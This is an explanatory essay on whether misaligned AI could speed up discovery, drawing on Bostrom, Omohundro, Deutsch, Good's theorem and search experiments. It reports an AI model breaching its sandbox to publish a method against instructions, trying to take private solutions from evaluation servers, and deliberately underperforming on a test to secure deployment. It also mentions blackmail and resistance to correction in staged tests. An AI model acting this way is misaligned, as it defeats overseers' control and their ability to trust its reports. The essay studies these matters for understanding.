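# Whether misaligned AI could generate novel knowledge and accelerate technological progress

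## What the question asks

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Philosophers, economists and AI developers disagree about whether such a system could discover things that people would not have looked for, and whether this would speed up technological progress. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work alone for long periods invented PowerCool, a better way of lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) towards the end of a language model's training. The model had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a hole in the software barrier around it and published the method on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

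Part of the disagreement comes from people using "misaligned" and "discovery" for different things.

### Misaligned AI

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts a system as misaligned whenever its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. This broad definition includes simple mistakes, such as a chatbot advising someone to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic. A narrower definition better suits a question about goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) reserves "misaligned" for outputs that systematically steer decisions towards outcomes other than the intended ones, which excludes merely getting a fact wrong.

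The usual explanation for why an AI system pursues the wrong thing is its training. In reinforcement learning, developers let a system try many actions, score the results and adjust the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, since nobody can write down "be helpful" or "do good science" as a number. Reward hacking means raising the proxy objective without doing what it was meant to measure. For example, if a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they close each hour, someone may learn to hang up on difficult callers, which raises the number without helping them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that capable AI systems often find unintended ways to get the reward, and that some knowingly break rules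 to do so. The paper adds that rewarding what a system does leaves its reasons undetermined, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training.

Misalignment comes in three grades, based on how far the system's goal is from the one it was assigned. In the mildest, *gaming a test*, the system pursues the score and neglects the task. OpenAI's long-running model did this when it was given a problem to solve and tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers.

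*Overriding instructions* to finish an assigned task is a different failing. The system does real work on what people asked for but breaks a rule that stands in the way, as in the PowerCool case. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) separates goal alignment (whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal set before it) from value alignment (whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its objectives are unclear or in conflict). A model that breaks through a barrier to deliver good work pursues the goal but fails to hold to the principles. Pachocki concedes that the two can be hard to separate, since anyone who truly cares about a goal also has to work out the intent behind it.

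The most serious case is a system with lasting goals of its own, which it would carry from one task to the next. According to CSIS, studies so far have not demonstrated that deployed frontier models have persistent objectives incompatible with human safety or control, although in staged tests models have hidden their abilities, resisted correction and tried blackmail. Pachocki expects some future agents to pursue their own objectives, and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people to achieve them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a common worry that such goals would come from training, which may leave a system with strange drives that happened to earn reward, and that those drives could turn catastrophic once the system is more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. Developers have seen systems game tests and override instructions, but claims about what a system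 with lasting goals would discover rest on theory and forecasts.

Experts disagree about where an assigned goal ends and an AI system's own goal begins. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant denied that AI has goals at all and blamed harm on human values imprinted into the model. Another considered an AI system that writes its own checklist while migrating a database for someone, and called even a subtask on that list "an AI goal". Persistence is a workable way to distinguish the two grades in dispute. A lasting goal would continue after the job, whereas the subtask ends once the database has moved, so breaking a rule to complete it is a case of overriding instructions.

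People often mistake two other things for misalignment. One is a base model, a language model that has learned to imitate patterns in an enormous body of text but has not yet been trained to be helpful and obedient. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) relay an influential account called the persona selection model, in which the base model has learned to simulate a whole range of characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Lacking alignment training does not by itself make a base model misaligned. If it proposes an odd hypothesis that the finished assistant would never offer, the reason may be the range of characters it can play rather than a wrong goal. A rival hypothesis is that the underlying model is itself an agent that merely acts the part of the Assistant and whose goals might be inscrutable. If that were true,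 it would be much harder to distinguish a base model from a misaligned one.

The other is a system that thinks in unfamiliar ways but still serves human aims. Writers call AI "alien" in several senses, which Pierucci and colleagues distinguish. A system can have a capability profile unlike any person's, goals that diverge from human intentions, or ideas that researchers were unlikely to formulate but can follow once they see them. Pierucci and colleagues add a stronger possibility, that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Only the divergent goals amount to misalignment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a system called Scientist AI, whose training would make it very unlikely to develop any preferences but which would still be useful for generating hypotheses. The opposite combination also exists. PowerCool came from a model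 that broke its instructions, but it is a learning-rate schedule, a familiar kind of object in the field.

### Novel knowledge

To count fully as novel knowledge, a finding must be correct and must be something no person already knew. Checking correctness matters more now that machines can write fluent research. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) warns that output can be coherent and impressive without bringing anyone closer to the truth.

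It must also lie beyond what people would soon have reached by themselves. This is a matter of degree, best measured in time, since bringing knowledge forward by fifty years is very different from bringing it forward by a month. Estimates of that time are shaky because we can't observe what would have happened without the AI. PowerCool arose in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model efficiently. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how quickly the record training time fell. The model that produced PowerCool was cutting the number of training steps, which is a different measure, but at that pace other participants could well have been close to something equivalent.

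People disagree about how far from human work AI findings are likely to fall. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* holds that AI is superb at exploring the "adjacent possible", the possibilities latent in existing knowledge, and leaves new conceptual frames to people. Even within those limits, AI could make new and correct findings that are decades ahead of their time. The same paper observes that AI can span areas of expertise that no one person has mastered, and people may take decades to notice a combination of two distant fields that is latent in what they know.

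A discovery, a technology and a benefit are also different things. A discovery is a finding, a technology is a device or procedure that people can build and use again, and a benefit is an improvement in somebody's life. Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in 1954, shows that a discovery and a working technology can come with serious harm. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb worked, and its designers learned that they had misunderstood it. The fallout killed people, though how many is still disputed, and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation.

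### Five links from a goal to faster technology

A misaligned system can speed up technology only if five conditions hold, and meeting one does not guarantee the next. The system needs a reason to do research (motive), and its goals must lead it to something new (search). Its findings must be correct (truth) and reach people (transmission), who must then turn them into working technology (use).

A system motivated to solve a problem may not search for anything new. The model that sought private solutions had a strong incentive to succeed, and that incentive led it to answers that already existed. A system that does search can reach false conclusions if it is looking for whatever scores well. According to CSIS, models confidently answer questions beyond their knowledge because feedback rewards them for seeming helpful. A research system under similar pressure could produce hypotheses that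 look excellent but are wrong.

A true finding may not lead to technological progress. CSIS recounts a case from research by OpenAI and Apollo in which a model taking a chemistry test found a note saying that developers would not deploy it if it performed too well. It reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly. A system could withhold a discovery in the same way. It might also produce a result that nobody can follow. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, lists opacity among the shortcomings of current systems, along with hallucination and limited robustness. A finding that people understand may still go unused because, as sceptics quoted by Rendall and colleagues point out, even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

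If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are only illustrative, and a system that makes thousands of attempts needs only a few of them to succeed.

People can also supply a link in the chain. Jedlička describes research set-ups in which the human scientist does little more than define the objective, prompt the system and supervise it. Defining the objective provides the motive. A system that games tests or overrides instructions therefore gets its reason to do research from the assignment, whereas a system with lasting goals would have to find that reason in its goals. The chain also helps identify what misalignment contributed in a particular case. OpenAI set the task that led to PowerCool, and the broken instruction most directly affected transmission, because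 it is why the public got the method at once.

### Who expects what

The main argument for expecting misaligned AI to make discoveries comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant system might therefore care only about paperclips. He also argued that very different final goals would lead to some of the same instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. His earlier article, *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), predicted that superintelligence would bring "explosive progress in all scientific and technological fields" because it would do research with superhuman efficiency.

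On another view, an AI with the wrong goals could not be truly creative. *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, by the physicist Deutsch (2019), argues that a search for understanding has no predetermined objective, because objectives are themselves ideas that the thinker revises along the way. Creativity forced into a "monomaniacal channel" gets worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, so if such a project failed, Deutsch expects it would end in stasis long before it turned the planet into paperclips. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) makes a related argument against Bostrom. It accepts that skill at reaching a given goal can serve any goal, but replies that an intellect exceeding humans in general could also reflect on its goals and change them. Both arguments count against a system that cannot question its goal, but much less against one that disobeys.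 Deutsch in fact hopes for a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", which would count as misaligned if it chose objectives that departed from what its developers intended.

Others take the prospect of rapid discovery seriously but doubt that people would benefit if the AI's goals were wrong. Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, but they worry mainly about a system that harms people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by consuming resources they need. Two of them, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that humans flourish only under very specific conditions, so most goals a powerful system might have would be bad for them. Pachocki also ties new therapies and material abundance to aligned AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* allows that some misaligned systems may pose a comparatively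 low risk of taking over, because the danger depends partly on whether a system plans across contexts or relies on habits tied to particular ones, and on whether its goals are open-ended. People would also have the best chance of learning something from these lower-risk systems.

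## Why an AI with other goals would do research

Many scientists do research out of curiosity, but an AI system might have none. Bostrom warns against assuming that a very intelligent machine would hold the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity. A misaligned system without curiosity would normally do research only when it helped achieve the system's goals. The argument that research would often help rests on two claims, that a machine's intelligence reveals little about its goals and that almost any goal would require some of the same means.

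### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine of any ability could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating more digits of pi. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. This makes the thesis fairly modest, since the skills used to plan a hospital could also be used to plan a bank robbery.

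Bostrom adds the caveats that a very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis is also about what is logically possible, so it leaves open how easily anyone could build a given combination of intelligence and goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book in which he restated his case, similarly stresses that his replies to critics rely on the idea that a machine *could* have final goals that stay stable and override everything else. Orthogonality therefore shows that a brilliant researcher with bizarre goals is possible, but not how likely one is to appear.

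Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily change what it wanted, even if it discovered moral truths. He draws support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent could have stronger desires that override them, or could become very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit may be right that this man is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a machine could get physics right while being indifferent to ethics.

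### Why different goals lead to research

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was the first to work out what machines with very different goals would have in common. His paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) lists four natural drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) he defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

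Omohundro's standard example is a robot that values only winning chess games against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he points out that the robot has to find and install a better search algorithm only once to improve every later game, so the sooner it does this, the more games benefit. The robot would also gain from more computing power and money. Omohundro expects such systems to develop new ways of using existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy, so even a machine with no interest in physics could have a reason to study fusion.

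An AI has more reason to do research the longer its goal lasts. Suppose that finding a better algorithm takes 100 hours of computing and then saves one hour per game. A robot with ten games left to play would lose 90 hours by looking for it, while a robot with a thousand games left would gain 900. Omohundro's argument is therefore strongest for systems with lasting goals. A system that games a test or breaks a rule to finish a job has reason to do research only as far as the test or job requires.

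Self-improvement also gives a machine a reason to study itself. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro observes that a system that changes its own software might accidentally alter its goals, which would be a disaster by the standards of its present goals, so it should first build a careful model of itself. He doubts that developers could prevent self-improvement by putting barriers around the code, because a capable system would treat the barriers as a problem to solve. For example, it might build another program to make the changes it cannot make itself. OpenAI's long-running model similarly treated its barrier as a problem to solve, although it was trying to publish PowerCool rather than improve itself.

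Bostrom turned these ideas into the instrumental convergence thesis, and two of the shared goals he describes bear directly on research. One is *cognitive enhancement*, or improving an agent's reasoning. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, so he expects agents with very different final goals to want it. He thinks they would also value many kinds of information, because knowing more helps them choose well. The other goal is *technological perfection*, which roughly means getting more of what the agent values from the same materials, energy or computing time. A program might look for algorithms that run faster on the hardware it has. A machine with no serious rivals might develop molecular manufacturing, or self-copying spacecraft that could reach resources beyond the Solar System.

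He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Few people feel an urge to fill in a tax return, but most do it because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with their other plans. An AI system could treat research the same way, doing it thoroughly but without any interest in it.

### What information is worth

The claim that agents value information whatever their goals has a mathematical basis. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, which is the average of how much the agent values each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea back to Frank Ramsey and the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. In a 1931 paper, Hosiasson described a photographer deciding whether to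 travel to a country town on Sunday, when he can take his pictures only if the weather is fine. A reliable forecast would be useful to him because it could change his decision.

Good's proof generalises this. Suppose an agent must choose among several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. If it acts at once, the most it can expect is

max over A of Σ P(H) · u(A, H)

Here P(H) is the probability of hypothesis H, u(A, H) is the utility of act A if H is true, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If the agent first runs a free test, it can choose a different act for each result E, and the most it can expect is

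Σ P(E) · [max over A of Σ P(H | E) · u(A, H)]

The outer sum runs over the possible results, and P(H | E) is the probability of H once the agent has seen E. Testing first has at least as high an expected value as acting at once, because the agent can ignore the result and choose the act it would have chosen without the test. The agent does better by choosing the best act for each result, unless a single act is best whatever the test shows.

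For example, suppose a machine has two methods of reaching its goal. Exactly one works, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Let V be the value of reaching the goal, and let failure be worth nothing. If the machine picks a method without testing, its expected utility is 0.5V. If it can run a perfect test first, it always picks the right method, and its expected utility is V. The test is therefore worth up to 0.5V, whether the goal is to cure a disease or to make a trillion paperclips.

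A test that gives the right answer only 80% of the time raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, so it is worth 0.3V. If the machine is already 90% sure of one method, the same test is worth nothing, because the machine would use that method whatever the result. Even a perfect test would then be worth only 0.1V. An agent like this has the most reason to investigate where it is very unsure and the answer would change what it does.

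Free evidence can sometimes do harm. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions, one of which is that making the observation does not itself affect how well the available acts would turn out. Wheeler describes the usual defence of the theorem, which is that learning has a hidden drawback in every supposed exception. Bostrom notes that the standard model also assumes that other agents cannot see into the one doing the learning, which matters for a misaligned system. If an experiment would let developers work out the system's real goals, the system might do better not to run it, even if the experiment had no other drawback.

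The theorem has a more serious gap when applied to novel knowledge. Good's agent starts with a complete list of acts and a list of hypotheses that covers every possibility, but much discovery consists of finding a method that was on nobody's list. The reasoning can be extended to say that if a search has a probability p of finding a method that raises the chance of success by d, the search is worth p × d × V. However, the agent has to estimate p and d before it knows what it is looking for, and Good's proof does not show how. The theorem explains why a machine with almost any goal would compare the options it knows about. Whether the machine would also look for new ones depends on how promising it expects the search to be.

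### When research stops paying

Real research always uses time, energy and computing power. An agent that cares only about its goal will do research only while it expects the research to advance that goal more than other uses of the same resources would. In the example with two methods, a perfect test would be a waste if the resources it used could otherwise have contributed more than 0.5V to the goal.

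Bostrom allows that an agent with access to reliable experts may have little use for knowledge of its own, and that some agents might even value ignorance of certain facts. One of his examples is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He adds that a machine with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it, cares too little about the distant future to invest in it, or fears that it would threaten the machine's own stability.

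Bostrom is more cautious on this point than Omohundro, who regards any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for improvement and expects systems to work at becoming more rational. In Bostrom's example, an agent whose probability estimates are inconsistent with one another could lose money to a clever bookmaker who offers it the right set of bets. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker gains little from making all its estimates consistent, and doing so takes effort. Bostrom's view is the stronger one, because an agent that puts more into gaining knowledge than it gets back is worse off by its own standards. Some goals even give an AI a reason to avoid research. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible.

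The time and resources that research takes matter much less to an agent with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because it could gain an enormous advantage. They also matter little to an agent with nothing better to do. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. It could keep checking for as long as no other action had a higher expected utility, and this endless investigation would produce almost no new knowledge.

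Instrumental convergence gives a misaligned AI a reason to do research, but it also suggests that the research would mostly be on ordinary subjects, even if the AI's goal were strange. The sand counter, the pi calculator and the paperclip maker would all benefit from faster algorithms, cheaper energy and better manufacturing, which human laboratories already work on. Their research would differ only where their goals required something more specialised, such as instruments for telling grains of sand apart under water.

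The AI's methods could still be original. According to Bostrom, people can predict from shared instrumental goals that an agent will pursue better technology, but not how, and a superintelligent agent might exploit undiscovered physical phenomena. The novelty would then come from the agent's ability, and a well-behaved system of equal ability might find the same thing. Bostrom also points out that whether a technology is better depends on who is judging. Mechanised looms made cloth more efficiently, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose them. An AI system would likewise judge its improvements by how well they served its own final goal.

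### When knowledge is the final goal

A machine could instead value knowledge for its own sake. In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) considers an AI system whose only goal is to "maximize wisdom", by which he means the amount of true information it holds. He imagines it building particle accelerators out of black holes and trying to create small universes to understand this one.

A machine whose final goal was knowledge would keep investigating after it learned which of two methods worked, to find out why it worked. A machine with some other final goal would have a reason to do the same only if the explanation seemed likely to help later. The knowledge-seeking machine would therefore be much more likely to do basic research with no application in sight, and it would make sacrifices that the other machine would refuse to make.

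Özkural doesn't consider a knowledge-seeking machine safe. It might torture people to measure how much pain they can bear, since the result would be new information. What it investigated would also depend on how its designers defined knowledge mathematically. Under some definitions, it might take apart whole star systems to store a digital record of them. A system built to predict as well as possible would put more value on general theories, because a good theory improves predictions in many areas. Özkural suggests pairing curiosity with a goal of preserving life, or confining the machine to a limited region and a fixed amount of energy. Without such limits, the machine could easily become misaligned even if its designers had chosen its goal, because they are unlikely to have intended it to torture people.

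### Objections

Deutsch believes that a mind tied to a fixed goal cannot be properly creative. If so, a misaligned AI would have a reason to do research but little ability to find new explanations. The reply is that an agent can keep its final goal while changing its instrumental goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns. An AI whose final goal is to make paperclips could give up a theory of metals, and the question that led to it, without changing that goal.

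Deutsch could answer that an idea nobody may criticise will distort the thinking around it. How much it distorts probably depends on the idea. A fixed desire to count sand would do physics little harm because it affects very few questions in physics, whereas a desire to show that a particular drug works would ruin the study of that drug. PowerCool shows that a system working towards an assigned objective can invent a useful method, but a learning-rate schedule falls far short of the new explanations Deutsch has in mind. His objection has not yet been tested on work comparable to a new scientific theory.

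The philosopher Nick Land attacks orthogonality for a different reason. In his 2013 essay *Against Orthogonality*, he treats the drives that Omohundro described as the real values of an advanced intelligence. He argues that a system devoted to becoming more intelligent will outcompete any system that diverts effort to something else, so competition will select for such systems. This doesn't refute the thesis as Bostrom states it, which concerns which agents are possible rather than which would survive. The paperclip maker might not lose, either, since it could put off making paperclips and spend everything on self-improvement for as long as it had rivals. If Land is right, AI systems have even more reason to do research, because the most successful ones will pursue greater intelligence for its own sake.

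According to Müller and Cannon, the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity works only by switching between two meanings of "intelligence". The argument combines the claim that AI could surpass people and escape their control with the claim that any intelligence can serve any goal. In their view, the first claim requires a broad intelligence that can also reflect on its goals, while the second is true only of skill at reaching a given goal.

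Bostrom uses the narrower meaning of intelligence throughout, and he says a system could be extremely powerful without being fully rational. Ambitious science might need the broader kind, since noticing that a whole field rests on a confused concept seems close to noticing that a goal is not worth having. But a machine that can reflect on its goals may still keep them. If it assesses a new goal by the standards of its present one, it will usually conclude that changing would be a mistake. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. If the narrower kind of intelligence is enough for research, Müller and Cannon's objection weakens the forecast of catastrophe more than the forecast of discovery.

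In the 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks how strong the convergence is. Gallow uses decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more options later. Gallow finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-improvement and gathering resources, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

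These findings give some support to the idea that an AI with other goals would do research, because knowledge often opens up new options and reduces the role of luck. The support is limited because Good's theorem shows only that free evidence does no harm under his assumptions, not that an agent would rather spend a day on research than on something else. Most facts about the world would be irrelevant to an agent with random desires. The best reply is that training does not produce random desires. Developers train AI systems on long and difficult tasks in which finding things out helps, so the resulting goals probably favour research more than random ones would. This reply makes the argument more plausible for the systems that companies are building, but accepting it means giving up the claim that almost any goal would lead to research and relying on empirical facts about training.

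### Does large-scale science require goals?

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue the converse, that any AI able to do new science on a large scale will be goal-directed. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They mean projects as big as curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, in which the AI replaces human researchers or at least speeds them up dramatically. An AI that made research 30 times faster would be doing about 97% of the work (1 − 1/30 ≈ 0.97).

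Barnett and Gillen begin with how people specify a task. Anyone can explain how to bake a cake by listing the steps, but nobody knows the steps that lead to a cure for cancer, so people can only describe the outcome they want, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. A system working towards that outcome will meet varied obstacles that nobody foresaw. Memorised responses would soon be inadequate, so the system must be able to work out for itself which new actions lead towards the outcome. Barnett and Gillen conclude that such a system will be "approximately consequentialist", meaning that its behaviour is well described as taking actions to bring about a particular future.

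They also argue that the goals would probably be wrong, partly because rewarding behaviour doesn't determine the goals behind it, as Rendall and colleagues also point out. Doing new science also requires a system to learn facts and skills it lacked during training, so the system that finishes a project will differ from the one its developers tested. If this is right, large-scale discovery and misalignment have a common source, and people could not use current training methods to get the discovery without a serious risk of misalignment.

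Barnett and Gillen assume, without trying to prove it, that AI will become capable of such projects. They say they are fairly confident in most of their individual claims but accept that mistakes could dramatically change the conclusion. They exempt simpler work, such as writing straightforward code, which they think an AI could do usefully and safely.

The most doubtful step is the one from pursuing an outcome during a project to having goals that outlast it. A system could work persistently on a cure for years and then stop. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues that a system can reason and plan very well without goals of its own, applying its intelligence to tasks when asked. However, whether a system's goals outlast the project matters less for its motive to do research than for safety. Over a project lasting years, better algorithms and instruments can save more work than they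 take to develop, so a system that cared only about finishing the project would still have most of the reasons to investigate that Omohundro attributed to his chess robot.

People might try to keep control of the goals by dividing a large project into short tasks and deciding after each one what to do next. Barnett and Gillen expect that having humans direct what an AI learns would greatly reduce efficiency. At 30 times the normal speed, a year's worth of research would take about twelve days, and the people in charge would have to understand each result quickly enough to choose the next question.

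## How the objective decides what gets discovered

No researcher, human or machine, can follow up every idea. If two AI systems with different goals both need faster algorithms, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect, their work will overlap there. Their other discoveries will depend on how each system spends the rest of its effort. Computer scientists treat choosing which ideas to pursue as a search problem. An algorithm proposes candidates, an objective function scores them, and the algorithm puts its next round of effort into the best candidates or variations on them. Reinforcement learning searches through actions this way. Evolutionary algorithms search through designs or programs, which they copy with small random changes over many generations.

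### Six lines of inquiry

Suppose two AI systems are equally capable and know the same facts, but one aims to prevent disease and the other, Bostrom's sand counter, aims to count grains of sand. Each scores the six lines of inquiry below from 0 to 10 by how much it expects the result to help its goal, and each has the resources to pursue three.

| Line of inquiry | Preventing disease | Counting sand |
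|---|---|---|
| A new antibiotic | 9 | 0 |
| A faster search algorithm | 8 | 8 |
| Cold storage for vaccines | 7 | 1 |
| Cheaper electricity | 6 | 6 |
| Telling small particles apart under water | 2 | 9 |
| How moving water sorts grains by size | 1 | 7 |

With a budget of three projects, the medical system chooses the antibiotic, the algorithm and the cold storage, while the sand counter chooses the algorithm and the two lines of research on particles and grains. Both would benefit from cheaper electricity, but neither works on it because each has three better options. With a budget of four, both would add electricity. With a budget of six, they would study the same things, so the objective matters most when there are far more ideas than resources to pursue them.

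Each system guesses its scores before doing the research. Suppose that telling small particles apart under water would let doctors detect a parasite in drinking water, giving it a true value of 10 for preventing disease. The medical system scored it 2, so it doesn't fund the research that would have shown the score was too low. The sand counter makes the discovery for reasons unrelated to health.

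An unusual objective can therefore lead to something that people would value but have underestimated. But the sand counter finds it only by luck, since it isn't looking for other people's mistakes. A system that picked three lines at random would include the underwater work half the time (in 10 of the 20 possible selections). The sand counter also misses the antibiotic and the cold storage, so people would gain from its choices only if someone else were already doing the medical work.

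### When aiming at a goal hides the way to it

The medical system's mistake is especially likely when a step towards the goal looks like a step away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they have to push their fingers further in, which at first seems to make things worse. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive, because a search that rewards visible progress will get stuck in a dead end.

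Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already produced. It scores a candidate x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th most similar behaviour, k is a number the researchers fix in advance, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. The algorithm compares each candidate with the current population and with an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. A candidate that repeats what many others have done therefore receives a very low score.

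Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The researchers evolved the networks in three ways that differed only in how they selected networks to copy. The first favoured robots that finished close to the goal, the second favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished, and the third selected robots at random. The number of runs that produced a robot able to solve the maze was as follows:

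| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

(A later passage of the paper gives four successes rather than three for goal-directed search in the hard maze.) In the medium maze, novelty search was also about three times faster, taking an average of 18,274 trials against 56,334 for goal-directed search. The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, and a robot has to move much further from the goal to get out of them. Goal-directed search kept favouring robots that ended up in the dead ends, while novelty search no longer did so once enough robots had been there.

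The last row of the table shows how much this advantage depended on the walls. Without them, the difference between five and two successes was not statistically significant. A robot could score as novel just by heading into empty space in a slightly different direction from the one before, which taught it nothing about mazes. Real research also has many untried options that are uninformative. For example, a chemist could spend a lifetime mixing household products in new proportions and learn almost nothing.

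Novelty search also relied on people to decide which differences mattered. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished. When they instead treated robots as alike if they finished equally far from the goal, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Although the goal did not guide the search, they still had to check every robot against it to know when to stop.

The experiment compares searching with a goal to searching without one. A misaligned AI, however, has a different goal, which can mislead it just as badly. A robot rewarded for reaching another corner of the maze would have a reason to leave the dead end, but it would find the original goal only if that lay on its route. The results therefore support Deutsch's suspicion of fixed objectives more than they support the idea that a wrong objective helps.

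### Different methods and different standards

A team of varied searchers might keep making progress where any one of them would get stuck. Hong and Page (2004) simulated this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The task is to find the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 6, 10 and 17. This solver looks 6 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 10 and then 17, and it stops when none of the three steps would take it higher. Hong and Page reported that ten solvers chosen at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better together than the ten with the best individual averages.

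In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation and got the same result. The teams she lists from one run suggest why. Three of her ten best solvers use the same steps, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders. Together, the ten best use only ten of the twenty possible step lengths, while a sample random team uses nineteen. A team whose members take turns gets stuck only where none of its steps leads higher, so the random team has fewer places to get stuck.

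Thompson credits randomness, which is known to improve many algorithms. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing the lists position by position. Teams that Thompson built to have the highest possible diversity on this measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. However, the measure treats the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though they contain the same steps, so her result is clearer evidence against the measure than against variety itself. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the diversity interpretation and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they define and measure diversity.

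Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which Thompson considers trivial. It assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck and that, whenever the search falls short of the best answer, someone in the pool can improve on it. A team containing every kind of solver then always succeeds, while a team of copies of the best solver sometimes fails. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) revises the assumptions and derives an opposite theorem, in which ability beats diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* replies that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but sees value in her point about randomness.

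The simulation's results also depend on the kind of problem. On smoother landscapes, where neighbouring answers have similar values, teams of the best performers do better than diverse teams, although a larger pool of methods can reverse this. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicates the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. At most, the models support the claim that variety helps when able searchers get stuck in the same places.

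Hong and Page's solvers use different methods to search for the same highest value. Because they all share this objective, the paper's result has little direct bearing on misalignment.

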